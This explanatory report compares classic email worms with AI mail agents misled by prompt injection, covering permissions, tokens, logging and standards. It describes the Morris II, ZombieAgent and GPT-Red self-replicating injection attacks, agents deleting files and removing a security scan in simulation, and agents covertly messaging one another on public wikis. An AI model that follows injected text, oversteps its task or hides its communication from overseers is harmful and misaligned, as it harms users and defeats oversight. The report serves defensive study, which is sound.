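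Most attackers made little use of the information in the account. Only 44 of the 154 attackers wrote to a substantial share of the owner's recent contacts. Another 63 wrote to recipients with little connection to the account, and 39 wrote to colleagues across the organisation. Just 7% of the 180 incidents involved a message tailored to the recipient or organisation. Ho and colleagues suggest that generic messages may have worked well enough that extra effort was not worthwhile.

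Recipients wrote back to 107 of the hijacked accounts, and in 27 cases the attacker replied to assure them that the message was genuine. Anyone who wrote back to the forged sender of a Klez email reached an innocent person, who could deny sending it. With a hijacked account, a reply goes to the attacker, so a phone call would have been a better check.

### Why the 2017 worm is closer to an AI agent than Klez is

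An AI agent that passed on a harmful message would resemble the Google Docs worm in three of the four steps of a hop. It would find recipients through the user's account, write under the user's real name and send through the provider's own service, all with access that the user had granted. Klez had no such access, so it needed workarounds for all three steps. An organisation that enforced DMARC perfectly could stop much of Klez's spread, but not that of the Google Docs worm or the AI agent.

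Emotet and the lateral phishing attacks suggest what such messages might look like. Emotet's operators had to steal conversations and move them between computers before they could send a plausible reply. A mailbox assistant already has the conversation, and its normal job is to answer in context. Most of the attackers whom Ho and colleagues studied did not tailor their messages, but that is because tailoring took human effort in 2018, and an agent would make it easy.

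The comparison with the 2017 Google Docs worm is weakest at the first step, where something acts on the message. Each new victim of the worm had to click a link and approve a request, and it did not spread through anyone who declined. An agent's user gave permission earlier, for good reasons, and may not be looking when the harmful message arrives. If the agent can send without confirmation, nobody has to make a mistake at that moment for the message to spread. But the 2017 application ran the attacker's code and did the same thing in every account, while an agent may read the injected text and continue its work without following it.

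Stopping the spread could also be harder. Google could shut down the malicious application without disrupting legitimate work because the application's only purpose was to deceive people. An agent with the same kind of access also handles legitimate mail, so cutting it off would interrupt useful work for its users. If the message passed between agents from several companies, no single company could withdraw access from all of them. The message would stay in people's mailboxes after a provider suspended one agent, and another agent might read it later.

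## How do an agent's identity and permissions differ from those of malware on a mail client?

Klez was a stranger's program that ran with the rights of whoever was using the computer. An AI agent is software that the user or the user's employer chose, and it has permission to use the mailbox. When an injected message misleads the agent, the only foreign thing in the system is text, and the agent uses its own, properly granted permissions for someone else's purpose.

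| | Klez on a home computer | A misled AI agent in a mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | A stranger's program | Software that the user or employer approved |
| What carries the harm | An attached file | Words in a message, page or file |
| What it can reach | Anything the user could reach on that computer | Whatever the user's grant covers |
| Name on the outgoing mail | Usually someone else's | The user's, or the agent's own |
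| How to stop it | Remove the program | Restrict or correct a tool that people still want |

Scanning files, the usual way to find an infection, works badly on agents. Antivirus companies recognised the Sober worm from the contents of its files, but an agent that has just followed an injected instruction normally has the same program files as one that ignored it, so a scanner has nothing to match.

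How much an agent can reach depends on how it is set up. An agent with permission to use only the mailbox has much less reach than Klez had, because it can't access the rest of the computer. But *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people running agents on their own machines under their own user accounts. Those agents have about as much reach as Klez had.

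### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. The name comes from an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the computer could run, had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging notes, and one customer gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

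Nobody had broken in, and the permission check worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the moment Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

A mailbox assistant can end up in the same position. Suppose Harold's company has an all-staff mailing list that accepts messages only from employees. A caterer emails Harold about Friday's lunch and asks for the menu to go to everyone. Harold has told his assistant to deal with the morning's mail, so the assistant posts the menu to the list. The list's server checks that the message comes from an employee's account and sends it to 400 people. The caterer has in effect used Harold's permission to post without anyone asking Harold, although he might well have agreed.

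Hardy's remedy was to combine a file's name with the permission to use it. Under this approach, known as capabilities, a customer gives the compiler permission for one file, and the compiler uses only that permission to save its notes. A customer with no right to the billing file has no permission for it to give. Similarly, Harold's assistant would handle the caterer's email with permission to reply only to the caterer.

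That would have stopped the menu, but it is harder to arrange for an agent than for a compiler, because a compiler's code fixes what it does with each input. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model takes in its standing instructions, its user's requests and other people's messages as a single body of text, and that all of it influences what the model produces. The model can't be relied on to keep the two authorities apart, so the software around it has to do that.

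OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI recommends limiting agents the same way, on the assumption that someone will sometimes mislead them.

### What a token allows, and for how long

An agent normally gets into a mailbox through OAuth, the permission system that the 2017 Google Docs worm abused. If Harold connects a new assistant to his work mail, the process goes roughly like this:

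1. The assistant sends Harold to his mail provider's sign-in page, along with a list of the permissions it wants. These permissions are called scopes.
2. Harold signs in on the provider's page and approves the list. The assistant never sees his password.
3. The provider gives the assistant an access token, a string of characters that stands for Harold's approval.
4. The assistant presents the token with every request, and the mail server checks that the token is valid and covers what the assistant wants to do.

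A scope permits a type of action, whatever the reason for it. Permission to send mail covers both a note about Friday's meeting and the caterer's menu. NIST notes that dissatisfaction with such broad scopes led to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much more specific permissions. With it, an assistant could in principle request permission to send one reply to one person.

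Access tokens expire, but their lifetimes vary widely. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for online login, recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent tasks. Members of the group that wrote the response had seen working systems whose tokens lasted four months. Many apps also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token without involving the user. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, expects refresh tokens to become more important as agents keep working long after the user has left.

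Short token lifetimes mainly protect against theft. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so a thief can use one until it expires. NIST also recommends tying a token to a secret key, which makes a stolen copy useless on its own. Neither measure does much to stop a misled agent, which rightfully holds both the token and the key and can renew the token normally. The agent can also send a message within a minute of following an injected instruction, before even a very short-lived token expires.

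Harold can withdraw his approval through the provider, and the provider can also withdraw it, as Google did for every victim in 2017. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes revocation as largely unsolved once agents delegate to one another. An agent may give a second agent a token with narrower permissions, and the second may give a third agent a token with still narrower ones. Some token formats allow this without contacting the original issuer, so there is no clear way to cancel the later tokens when Harold withdraws his approval.

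South therefore suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, as well as how long the token lasts. A token that allowed only three messages would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the problem for a week, unless one of those messages went to a mailing list. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from deleting its identity. A compromised agent that loses only its current access may still be registered, and could use that registration to regain access.

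### Reading mail, finding contacts and sending

Google and Microsoft let apps request permission to read mail, look up contacts and send mail as separate scopes. The separation matters partly because, according to OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In a mailbox, the source is incoming mail and the sink is the ability to send.

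An agent that can only read mail might give Harold a misleading summary of the caterer's email, but it can't write to anyone. An agent that can only send mail, such as one that sends a fixed reminder every Monday, never reads messages from strangers. An agent that can only access contacts can see a list of names but can't message them.

An agent needs only permission to read and send mail to pass a harmful message on, because the mailbox supplies the recipients, as it did for ExploreZip. Access to contacts lets the agent also reach people who haven't written lately. Contacts may also include job titles and departments, which would help the agent write a more plausible message than Klez could.

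An agent with all three powers removes a decision that a person used to make. Before Harold had an assistant, the caterer's line could reach 400 people only if an employee read it and chose to pass it on. The employee might have forwarded it without much thought, but would probably have hesitated if a stranger asked them to send something odd to the whole company.

People still have understandable reasons to grant all three. Each looks harmless on a consent screen, and nobody knows in advance what an assistant will need. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, but do not answer, how an organisation can grant an agent only what its task requires when no one can fully predict its actions.

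Incremental consent is a partial answer. An assistant can start with permission to read mail and request permission to send when a task first requires it. Auth0's *MCP November 2025 Specification Update* (2026) lists incremental consent among the changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to mail systems and other tools. This protects users who never need the assistant to send mail. But once Harold approves sending for one legitimate task, the assistant can both read and send until the grant ends.

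Dividing the powers between two agents helps only if little passes between them. If the reading agent forwards whole emails to the sending agent, it forwards the caterer's line too. It would have to pass on something much narrower, such as a date and a yes or no.

### Acting as the user, or under its own name

The simplest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the user's login. NIST says this has quickly become common, at home and at work. The OpenID Foundation reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' logins to examine documents for mergers, and that insurers have AI agents deciding claims under human adjusters' names. South calls this impersonation, because the service can't distinguish the agent from the person. Agents that operate a web browser the way a person does can cause the same confusion, since they click through pages meant for the user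 and bypass the token system.

South wants to replace impersonation with delegation, in which the token identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. Harold's mail server could then identify requests his assistant made with his permission, and apply stricter rules to the assistant than to Harold. For example, it might let Harold post to the all-staff list but require approval for the assistant's posts.

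An agent can also have its own account and address. The company can give that account fewer rights than any employee has, and can close it without locking anyone out. Microsoft, Okta and others sell systems that register agents in a company's directory much like staff, although South notes that different vendors' systems don't yet work together well. The OpenID Foundation's main recommendation is that agents should have distinct identities instead of borrowed logins, and either a separate account or a two-name token could meet it.

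The two arrangements look quite different to the person who receives the mail. A two-name token lets the mail server record the assistant's involvement, but the message that reaches Janet can still have only Harold's name in the "From" field. It will also pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, since it does come from his company. A message from the assistant's own address at least shows Janet that Harold may not have written it. This matters for the comparison with Klez because people act on a message partly because of the sender's name.

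Separate accounts create a problem when several people share an agent. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent serving a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Limiting the agent to what all twelve may do will often make it useless, but allowing it to do whatever any of them may do lets the most junior member use the most senior member's permissions through it, which is the confused deputy problem again. The Foundation says that current standards have no way to express such combinations of permissions.

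### Who sent the message?

An inspection of Harold's computer could clear him of sending Klez. When his AI assistant emails the caterer's menu, the message really does come from his account, although he never decided to send it. His computer is also clean in this case, but that doesn't show that the message came from somewhere else.

Harold might have written the email himself or asked the assistant to write it. The assistant might have exceeded its instructions on its own, the caterer's line might have misled it, or a thief might have used a stolen token. If the assistant uses Harold's login, the mail log shows only that Harold's account posted to the all-staff list at 9:03 in every case. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from US and allied security agencies, describes the same problem with compromised agents that approve payments while their activity looks legitimate in the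 logs.

The OpenID Foundation says that each time an agent receives or passes on a permission, the system should log who issued it, which agent received it, which person was behind the request, what the permission covered and when it was valid. The log should also include any limits added to the permission along the way and the final decision by the service the agent contacted. An investigator could then establish that Harold's assistant posted the menu and that the permission Harold granted allowed it to.

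Those details still don't show why the assistant posted it. The assistant used the same token under the same grant whether Harold or the caterer asked for the post. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked for logs that separate what the human intended from what the agent did. That requires at least three more records: what Harold asked for, what the assistant read before it acted, and whether Harold confirmed the post. In the caterer's case, they might read as follows.

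- 9:01: Harold asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail.
- 9:02: The assistant opens an email from the caterer.
- 9:03: The assistant posts a menu to the all-staff list. Harold has not confirmed it.

With these entries, an investigator would know to look at the caterer's email and could then search for other mailboxes that had received the same text. Booth and colleagues include such records among the topics for NIST's planned project, which would track where an agent's prompts and data came from. They also ask how to prevent tampering with the records.

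The agent's exact version also matters. The OpenID Foundation points out that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if their standing instructions differ, and that existing identity systems can't represent this. If an investigator tests Harold's assistant a month later, after an update, it may ignore the caterer's line.

A user's confirmation is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than it looks. NIST warns that people who face constant requests start to click "allow" by reflex, just as some people approve a malicious login after a flood of prompts on their phone. A log would then record that Harold approved the post, even though he had made no real choice.

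South describes a conflict between accountability and privacy, because detailed logs that trace an agent across many services also build up a profile of its user. If the logs include the emails that the assistant read, somebody has to protect that second copy too.

Even with a complete log, people could disagree about who is to blame, because the caterer wrote the line, Harold connected the assistant, his employer permitted it and another company built it. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a proposal that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can touch. Under that rule, Harold or a manager would answer for granting the permission, which is fairer than blaming Harold for sending the email.

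### One switch for everyone, or none

Many people never installed Microsoft's 2001 patch for the flaw that Klez used. A company that runs an agent as an online service can change the model, restrict a tool or cut off the connection to a mail system for all its users at about the same time, without waiting for them to install anything. OpenAI, for example, built a check for when ChatGPT is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, and applied the same mechanism to its Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool.

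There seems to be no public case of an AI company cutting off a mail connector for all its users to stop a harmful message, so nobody knows how quickly a company would do it. The shutdown of the fake Google Docs application is a poor guide, because that application had no legitimate users to disrupt.

Central operation also means that many users share the same weakness. Text that misleads Harold's assistant has a fair chance of misleading Janet's, especially if they work for the same company and use the same product with the same settings. Models don't react identically every time, but in an office where everyone uses the same assistant, an injected message could exploit the same weakness at each hop. A faulty update would also reach everyone at once.

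Self-hosted agents can't be switched off centrally. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. It works with more than 50 messaging platforms. Owners can require approval for certain actions, but by default the model can use tools without it. The developers can publish a safer version, but each owner has to install it, which was also the problem with the 2001 patch.

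Other companies can still interfere with a self-hosted agent. The mail provider can revoke its token, and if the agent rents its model from an AI company, that company can refuse to serve it. Both would first have to recognise the agent as affected, and an agent that uses its owner's password looks like the owner. Neither control works on an agent that runs a freely downloadable model and uses a private mail server. Variety among self-hosted agents may offer some protection, because owners can choose different models and a harmful message that works on one may fail on another.

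### What the standards bodies propose

According to South, the first version of MCP had no authentication at all. Its developers then adopted OAuth, but let any program register itself with a service automatically, without proof of who had made it. This led to many anonymous programs, which South considers a serious flaw. The November 2025 version of MCP added a way for an agent to identify itself by a web address where its maker publishes its details. Checking such an address might have exposed the 2017 application that called itself "Google Docs".

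The developers have also added an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets a company decide centrally which agents may connect to which services, so employees no longer approve each connection themselves. The Model Context Protocol Blog now describes the extension as stable. The Agentic AI Foundation says that the July 2026 version of MCP also requires agents to verify which server issued an authorisation, which prevents attacks that confuse one server with another.

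The OpenID Foundation is testing whether products from different companies can use these methods together. Its *Call for participation* names two aims: only authorised agents should reach a company's systems, and an agent's identity should remain valid when the agent connects to another organisation. The foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) schedules the results for 7 to 9 December 2026. To succeed, a participant only has to demonstrate one feature with one partner. Good results would show that the products can exchange tokens correctly, which is useful, but the plan includes no test with a misled agent.

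In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) approved two further drafts. One gives services a standard way to tell an agent that it needs something else, such as a manager's approval, before it can take an action. In the Foundation's example, an agent tries to make a large payment, a manager approves it through the company's usual process, and the system checks its rules again before any money moves. A company could treat posts to its all-staff list the same way. The other draft helps services check an agent's permissions each time it uses a tool through MCP. The group is still revising both drafts.

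NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents, with a practical guide as the eventual product. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. The web page of the NIST centre in charge, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", although the centre has published a summary of the responses. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

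The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, set up a working group on agents in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). NIST considers such efforts important for consumers, who have no IT department to manage their agents, but says the work is still early.

None of these proposals would by itself have stopped the caterer's menu, because Harold's assistant was genuine, its token was valid and it had permission to post. The OpenID Foundation acknowledges that its OpenID Federation standard, which helps organisations decide whose agents to trust, does not address prompt injection. Better identity systems would mainly limit what a misled agent can do and make its actions easier to trace afterwards.

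The largest gap is in dealings between agents and other organisations, where a spreading message would be hardest to contain. South concludes that current methods work well inside one company but much less well between companies. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person through three agents to an outside service, which may see only the last agent's name. NIST's project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first.

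Companies also need a quick way to warn one another. If Harold's employer shuts down his assistant, the caterer's company and Janet's may have no automatic way of finding out. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such alerts. Olivier, who co-chairs another of the Foundation's working groups, says the group responsible for the framework is extending it to agents.

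## Have AI assistants been made to collect contacts or pass harmful messages on?

In tests, researchers have made AI assistants collect contacts and pass harmful messages on. One team got a simulated assistant to copy a harmful message into new emails, another got ChatGPT to gather addresses from an inbox, and OpenAI found that its agents would repeat an injected message in mail, files and chat. In each case, at least one of the four steps of a hop was missing or simulated. There seems to be no confirmed case outside tests.

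### Morris II and the simulated mailboxes

The earliest of these experiments dates from March 2024. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named their attack Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. They aimed it at email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants store the user's mail in a database. When the user writes a message, the assistant looks up the most similar stored messages and gives them to the language model as background, so a reply about a contract can draw on earlier emails about it.

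An attacker sends one email containing a self-replicating prompt injection, and the assistant stores it in the database with the user's other emails. The injection has no effect until the user writes about something similar and the search retrieves the attacker's email. The model then copies the injection into the new draft, along with personal details from other stored emails. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it too.

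The first version of the attack worked on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, according to the security writer Schneier in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. In a second form of the attack, instructions inside an image made the assistant forward the message to other people. A later revision of the paper used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for the main experiments and added tests on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond.

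For the main experiment, the researchers wrote their own email assistant and filled it with real emails from Enron, the American energy company. They picked 20 employees at random and gave each one a database of 50 received and 50 sent emails, plus the harmful message. The assistant then did each of three tasks 1,000 times: writing an email from a subject line, expanding a draft, and answering an incoming email.

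The main score combined three rates: how often the search found the harmful message, how often the model copied it word for word, and how often the output included at least one personal detail from the stored mail. With 20 emails as background, the assistant's combined rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, which gave the search less to match. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the message would reach a new assistant about once every five emails.

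Most of the failures seem to have come from the search rather than from any resistance by the model. In a separate test over several hops, the researchers always included the harmful message among the background emails, and at first the model copied it and leaked personal data more than 90% of the time. By contrast, when the search was set to retrieve 70% of the mailbox, it found the message between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the harmless text at the top. The software used to measure similarity also made a large difference. The one-in-five figure therefore applies only to this design, and an assistant that handled stored mail differently could do much better or much worse.

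The figure also depends on every recipient having the same sort of assistant and every user sending the draft unedited. The second condition is doubtful because the leaked details appear in the text of the email, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a person checking the draft could see them. However, they counted only exact copies. A slightly altered copy might have worked just as well, so the true copying rate could be higher.

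Morris II collected contacts but did not use them to spread. The injected text could change what an email contained but not where it went, which depended on whom the user was writing to. The names, phone numbers and addresses that the model gathered went to that recipient, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues say the leak was meant to embarrass the users.

The model was also bad at collecting addresses. In a version of the test that asked only for email addresses, 26% of those it listed weren't in the 10 emails it had been given, rising to 37% with 100 emails. It often made up a full address from somebody's name. Klez didn't have this problem because it copied the addresses it found in files. An agent that looked people up in a contact list probably wouldn't have it either, so this weakness may not last.

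The experiment tested the first of the four steps best, since the model did act on the message. The recipients came from ordinary correspondence, much as ExploreZip's did, and the email would have carried the user's real name. But nobody sent any emails. The researchers treated the model's output as an email from one employee to the next. They did not test the attack on existing products, to avoid releasing a worm, but they argue that the assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace have the features it needs. PromptRiskDB, a website that catalogues attacks on AI systems, lists Morris II as an "exercise", which seems accurate.

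### ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's mail connector

ZombieAgent involved ChatGPT, a product that people were already using. ChatGPT's connectors give it access to a user's accounts on outside services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. Radware, which sells security products, describes in *ZombieAgent* several ways an attacker could mislead ChatGPT through these connections. In the simplest, the attacker hid instructions in an email. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to read the email.

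Much of Radware's work concerned stolen data. The researchers got ChatGPT to leak information from connected accounts and from the user's past chats. They also planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next, so that it kept leaking later conversations. Such an instruction could remain in memory even after the user deleted the email that brought it in.

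One of the techniques was meant to spread the harmful message. ChatGPT gathered addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server then sent the message to them. This is much like Klez's contact harvesting, because the addresses became the next targets. But ChatGPT did not send the message itself, though TechRadar's description of commands that could use the inbox to propagate further, "like a worm", could suggest that it did.

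The difference affects how much recipients would trust the message. If ChatGPT had sent it through the victim's account, it would have come from a real acquaintance's address and passed the usual sender checks. A message from the attacker's server lacks that advantage. Sending from the attacker's server is closer to the method of Emotet, whose operators took material from one victim's computer and sent mail from somewhere else.

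ZombieAgent also depended on the attacker keeping a server running. Taking down that server would have stopped the next round of messages, although it would not have removed instructions already stored in people's ChatGPT accounts. Klez, by contrast, kept spreading regardless of what its author did, because every infected computer had the whole program.

BeyondMachines reports that Radware told OpenAI about the flaws in September 2025 and that OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. Three months is a fairly long time for a flaw that exposed people's mail, but ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so users presumably got the fix without installing anything. The fix covered the specific routes Radware had reported. ZombieAgent built on ShadowLeak, an earlier Radware finding, so another variant would not be surprising.

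Radware also warned that companies would struggle to detect such an attack, because it happens in the cloud and not on their own machines. Radware has a commercial interest in saying this, but the point seems sound. An employer cannot inspect what a chatbot does on the chatbot company's servers the way it can scan an employee's laptop for Klez.

It is unclear whether anyone outside Radware used these techniques. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states, in a summary labelled "AI generated", that data thefts had already occurred before the fix. Radware presents the attacks as its own demonstrations, so the claim is probably a misreading of those. It would need a named victim or a statement from OpenAI to count as evidence.

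Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, mentions that the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent system, in September 2026. Someone could enter text in a sales enquiry form that misled the agent into giving up customer data, without any employee clicking anything. Salesforce had already fixed all three flaws by 19 August. Customer databases hold contact details, as address books do, so this shows that mail assistants aren't the only agents that can be used to harvest contacts. However, the flaws did not involve a message that copied itself.

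### OpenAI's agents repeated the message themselves

ZombieAgent left out the step in which the agent itself passes the message on. OpenAI tested that step in simulation and described the results in a post on 25 September 2026, "Self-replicating prompt injections exist".

The finding came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that they learn to resist. In June 2026, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a goal. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology publisher, the injection had to get the target model to repeat the injection on a public output channel, where others could read it. OpenAI asked for self-copying, so GPT-Red did not come up with it on its own, but the result shows that an automated search could find text that worked.

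In the published examples, the target for the email and file tasks was a research version of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the attacking model was also based on GPT-5.4-mini. For a task in Slack, the workplace chat service, the target was the larger GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.5 found the attack. All the tasks were simulated, so the agent's tool calls didn't affect real accounts.

In the email example, a user asks the agent to answer a message from a personal trainer's assistant and book the next session for Thursday at five. The message contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email. The agent does both, so its reply contains the hidden text, and another agent reading the reply could follow the same instructions. The harm is trivial, similar to that of the soup recipe in the newsletter. Most people would not find the copy strange, because quoting an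 earlier message is normal in email.

This example is a limited model of a worm because the agent replies to the trainer's office, which sent the original message. The injection reaches nobody new unless someone else is copied in or the thread later goes to another person. ExploreZip also spread by replying, but to people who had written about other things and did not yet have the worm.

The file example did more damage within the simulation. The user asks for an Excel workbook made from data that contains a false system warning. The agent deletes a folder of reports and then copies the injected text into a file. Cross reports that in another case the agent removed a security scan from the script that builds a piece of software. A file isn't sent to anyone, so this kind of copy would spread only if another agent opened it. In that way it is more like the older computer viruses that spread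 on shared disks than like address-book worms.

The Slack example comes closest to a mail worm. A series of messages gradually draws the agent away from its user's task, until it messages particular recipients and reposts the injection. The injected instructions seem to have determined who received the message, which Morris II could not do. However, the agent was apparently told whom to write to, and there is no sign that it searched the user's contacts for new people.

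In this last case, which CBINEWS calls a multi-hop attack, the hops were successive messages that one agent read. The harmful message did not go on to affect a second agent in any of OpenAI's examples. As Cross points out, they show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents. A second agent might well have followed the copied text, particularly if it ran on the same model, but that is an inference.

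*OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it published the finding because this type of injection was new, not because of an incident. The type was not entirely new, because Cohen and colleagues had described self-replicating prompts two and a half years earlier. OpenAI's work still added something important. In Morris II, people wrote the harmful text and the assistant only produced drafts, whereas in OpenAI's tests a model found the text and the targets were agents that could send messages and delete files. OpenAI also confirmed that its own models were vulnerable.

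The examples show that such copying is possible, but not how often an agent would do it in ordinary use. A search that tries many injections and keeps the ones that work will turn up some successes. OpenAI has since added self-copying to the attack goals it trains its models to resist, so later models should be harder to mislead in this way.

### Has it happened outside tests?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of AI agents passing a harmful message from one person to the next through their contacts. OpenAI said in September that it had seen no sign of self-replicating injections outside its training and evaluation settings, including in real security incidents.

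This is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds. Klez was hard to miss because it filled mailboxes with attachments that antivirus software could recognise. A paragraph of text that an assistant quotes at the bottom of a reply looks like ordinary mail, and an account's log may not record that an agent wrote it. To confirm a case, investigators would have to find the same text in at least two mailboxes and show that an agent, not a person, had sent it on. A small outbreak that did little harm could easily go unnoticed, though one on the scale of Klez probably could not.

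Three events in 2026 prompted comparisons with worms or raised similar worries.

Early in the year, much of the concern was about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages and read one another's posts. Many of them ran on OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent. *The rise of Moltbook*, a news article from that period, warned of "prompt worms", its name for self-replicating prompt injections. After a service called MoltBunker offered to preserve self-copying files of agent instructions, some commentators suggested that the agents were building infrastructure for their own survival. According to the article, a person had probably seen a chance to get cryptocurrency out of OpenClaw's users.

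The article treated MoltBunker's design as partly workable, and the general worry is reasonable because agents on Moltbook read text from strangers all day, often with nobody watching. But this was a warning about what could happen. Even if a self-copying post had spread there, it would have reached the site's readers, not a particular victim's contacts. To spread like a mail worm, the post would have had to get agents to copy it from the site into their owners' messages.

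Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises an investigation by four researchers into agents that passed messages to one another on a large scale. OpenAI was training the agents and had given them web research tasks, during which they discovered that they could edit public wikis. From May 2026 they exchanged thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They made about 13,000 edits in one week in June. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, and they were leaving each other answers.

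Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that researchers had found similar activity on at least 12 more websites. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026), put the number at 10 or more. OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'*. Mowshowitz (2026) cites visits to the wiki by OpenAI's own computers in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* to argue that the company had known for some time and chose not to disclose it.

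This was serious, but it was not much like Klez. The agents all belonged to one company and were working on similar tasks. No outsider had misled them, and they had no victim's address book or account to use. They left messages on a page for other agents to find. Some agents did make spare copies of pages when a moderator began deleting them, but they did so to keep useful answers available, whereas Klez's copies served only to produce more copies.

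The incident does provide evidence about the first step: agents read text that other agents had left on a public site and found it useful enough to keep coming back. It also shows that agents can find ways of passing messages that their operator did not intend. Counting the agents with permission to send mail may therefore understate how many can communicate.

The wiki story and OpenAI's post on self-replicating injections came out three weeks apart, and some accounts conflated them. A headline from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词*, suggested that OpenAI's models might have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the web. The article mentions that the American politician Andrew Yang told CNBC the head of an AI lab believed something similar, and then cites OpenAI's post as support. Neither finding supports the headline, because OpenAI had reported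 those injections only from simulated settings, and the wiki messages, which did appear on the public web, were mostly answers to a research task.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance identified a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools as the main elements of the attack (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency.

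The tool's role is a good reason to worry about what agents inside a company can reach. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack, and that the attack exposed failures in workplace AI security. The reported findings do not seem to include any spread through contacts. The attackers spent months working towards a few people with access to the money, and a message that spread by itself to everyone in an address book would have made them much easier to notice.

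Binance's response also fit a targeted break-in. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the credentials connected with the affected engineers. If the tool had been mailing a harmful message to colleagues and partners, Binance would also have had to trace the recipients and warn them before their own agents read it.

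## Why would an agent believe a message that claims to come from a colleague?

Suppose Janet's assistant receives a message in Harold's name, asking it to send a notice to everyone on her project. It could judge the request by the name shown, the account that sent it, the fact that another agent in the company wrote it, or the message's claim that somebody has approved it. A Klez email had little more than a name to make it believable, but a message from a misled agent may have all four. Technical checks can verify some of these much better than others.

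| Ground for trust | What Janet's assistant sees | What a technical check can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed name | "Harold" beside the message | Whether the account behind the name is Harold's |
| Verified account | The message came from Harold's account | That it did, but not who or what was using the account |
| Another agent in the same system | Harold's assistant wrote it | Which agent sent it, but not whose wishes it was following |
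| Claim of authority or prior permission | The message mentions that Janet's manager has agreed | Only claims that the system can look up in a record it trusts |

### A false owner in a live test

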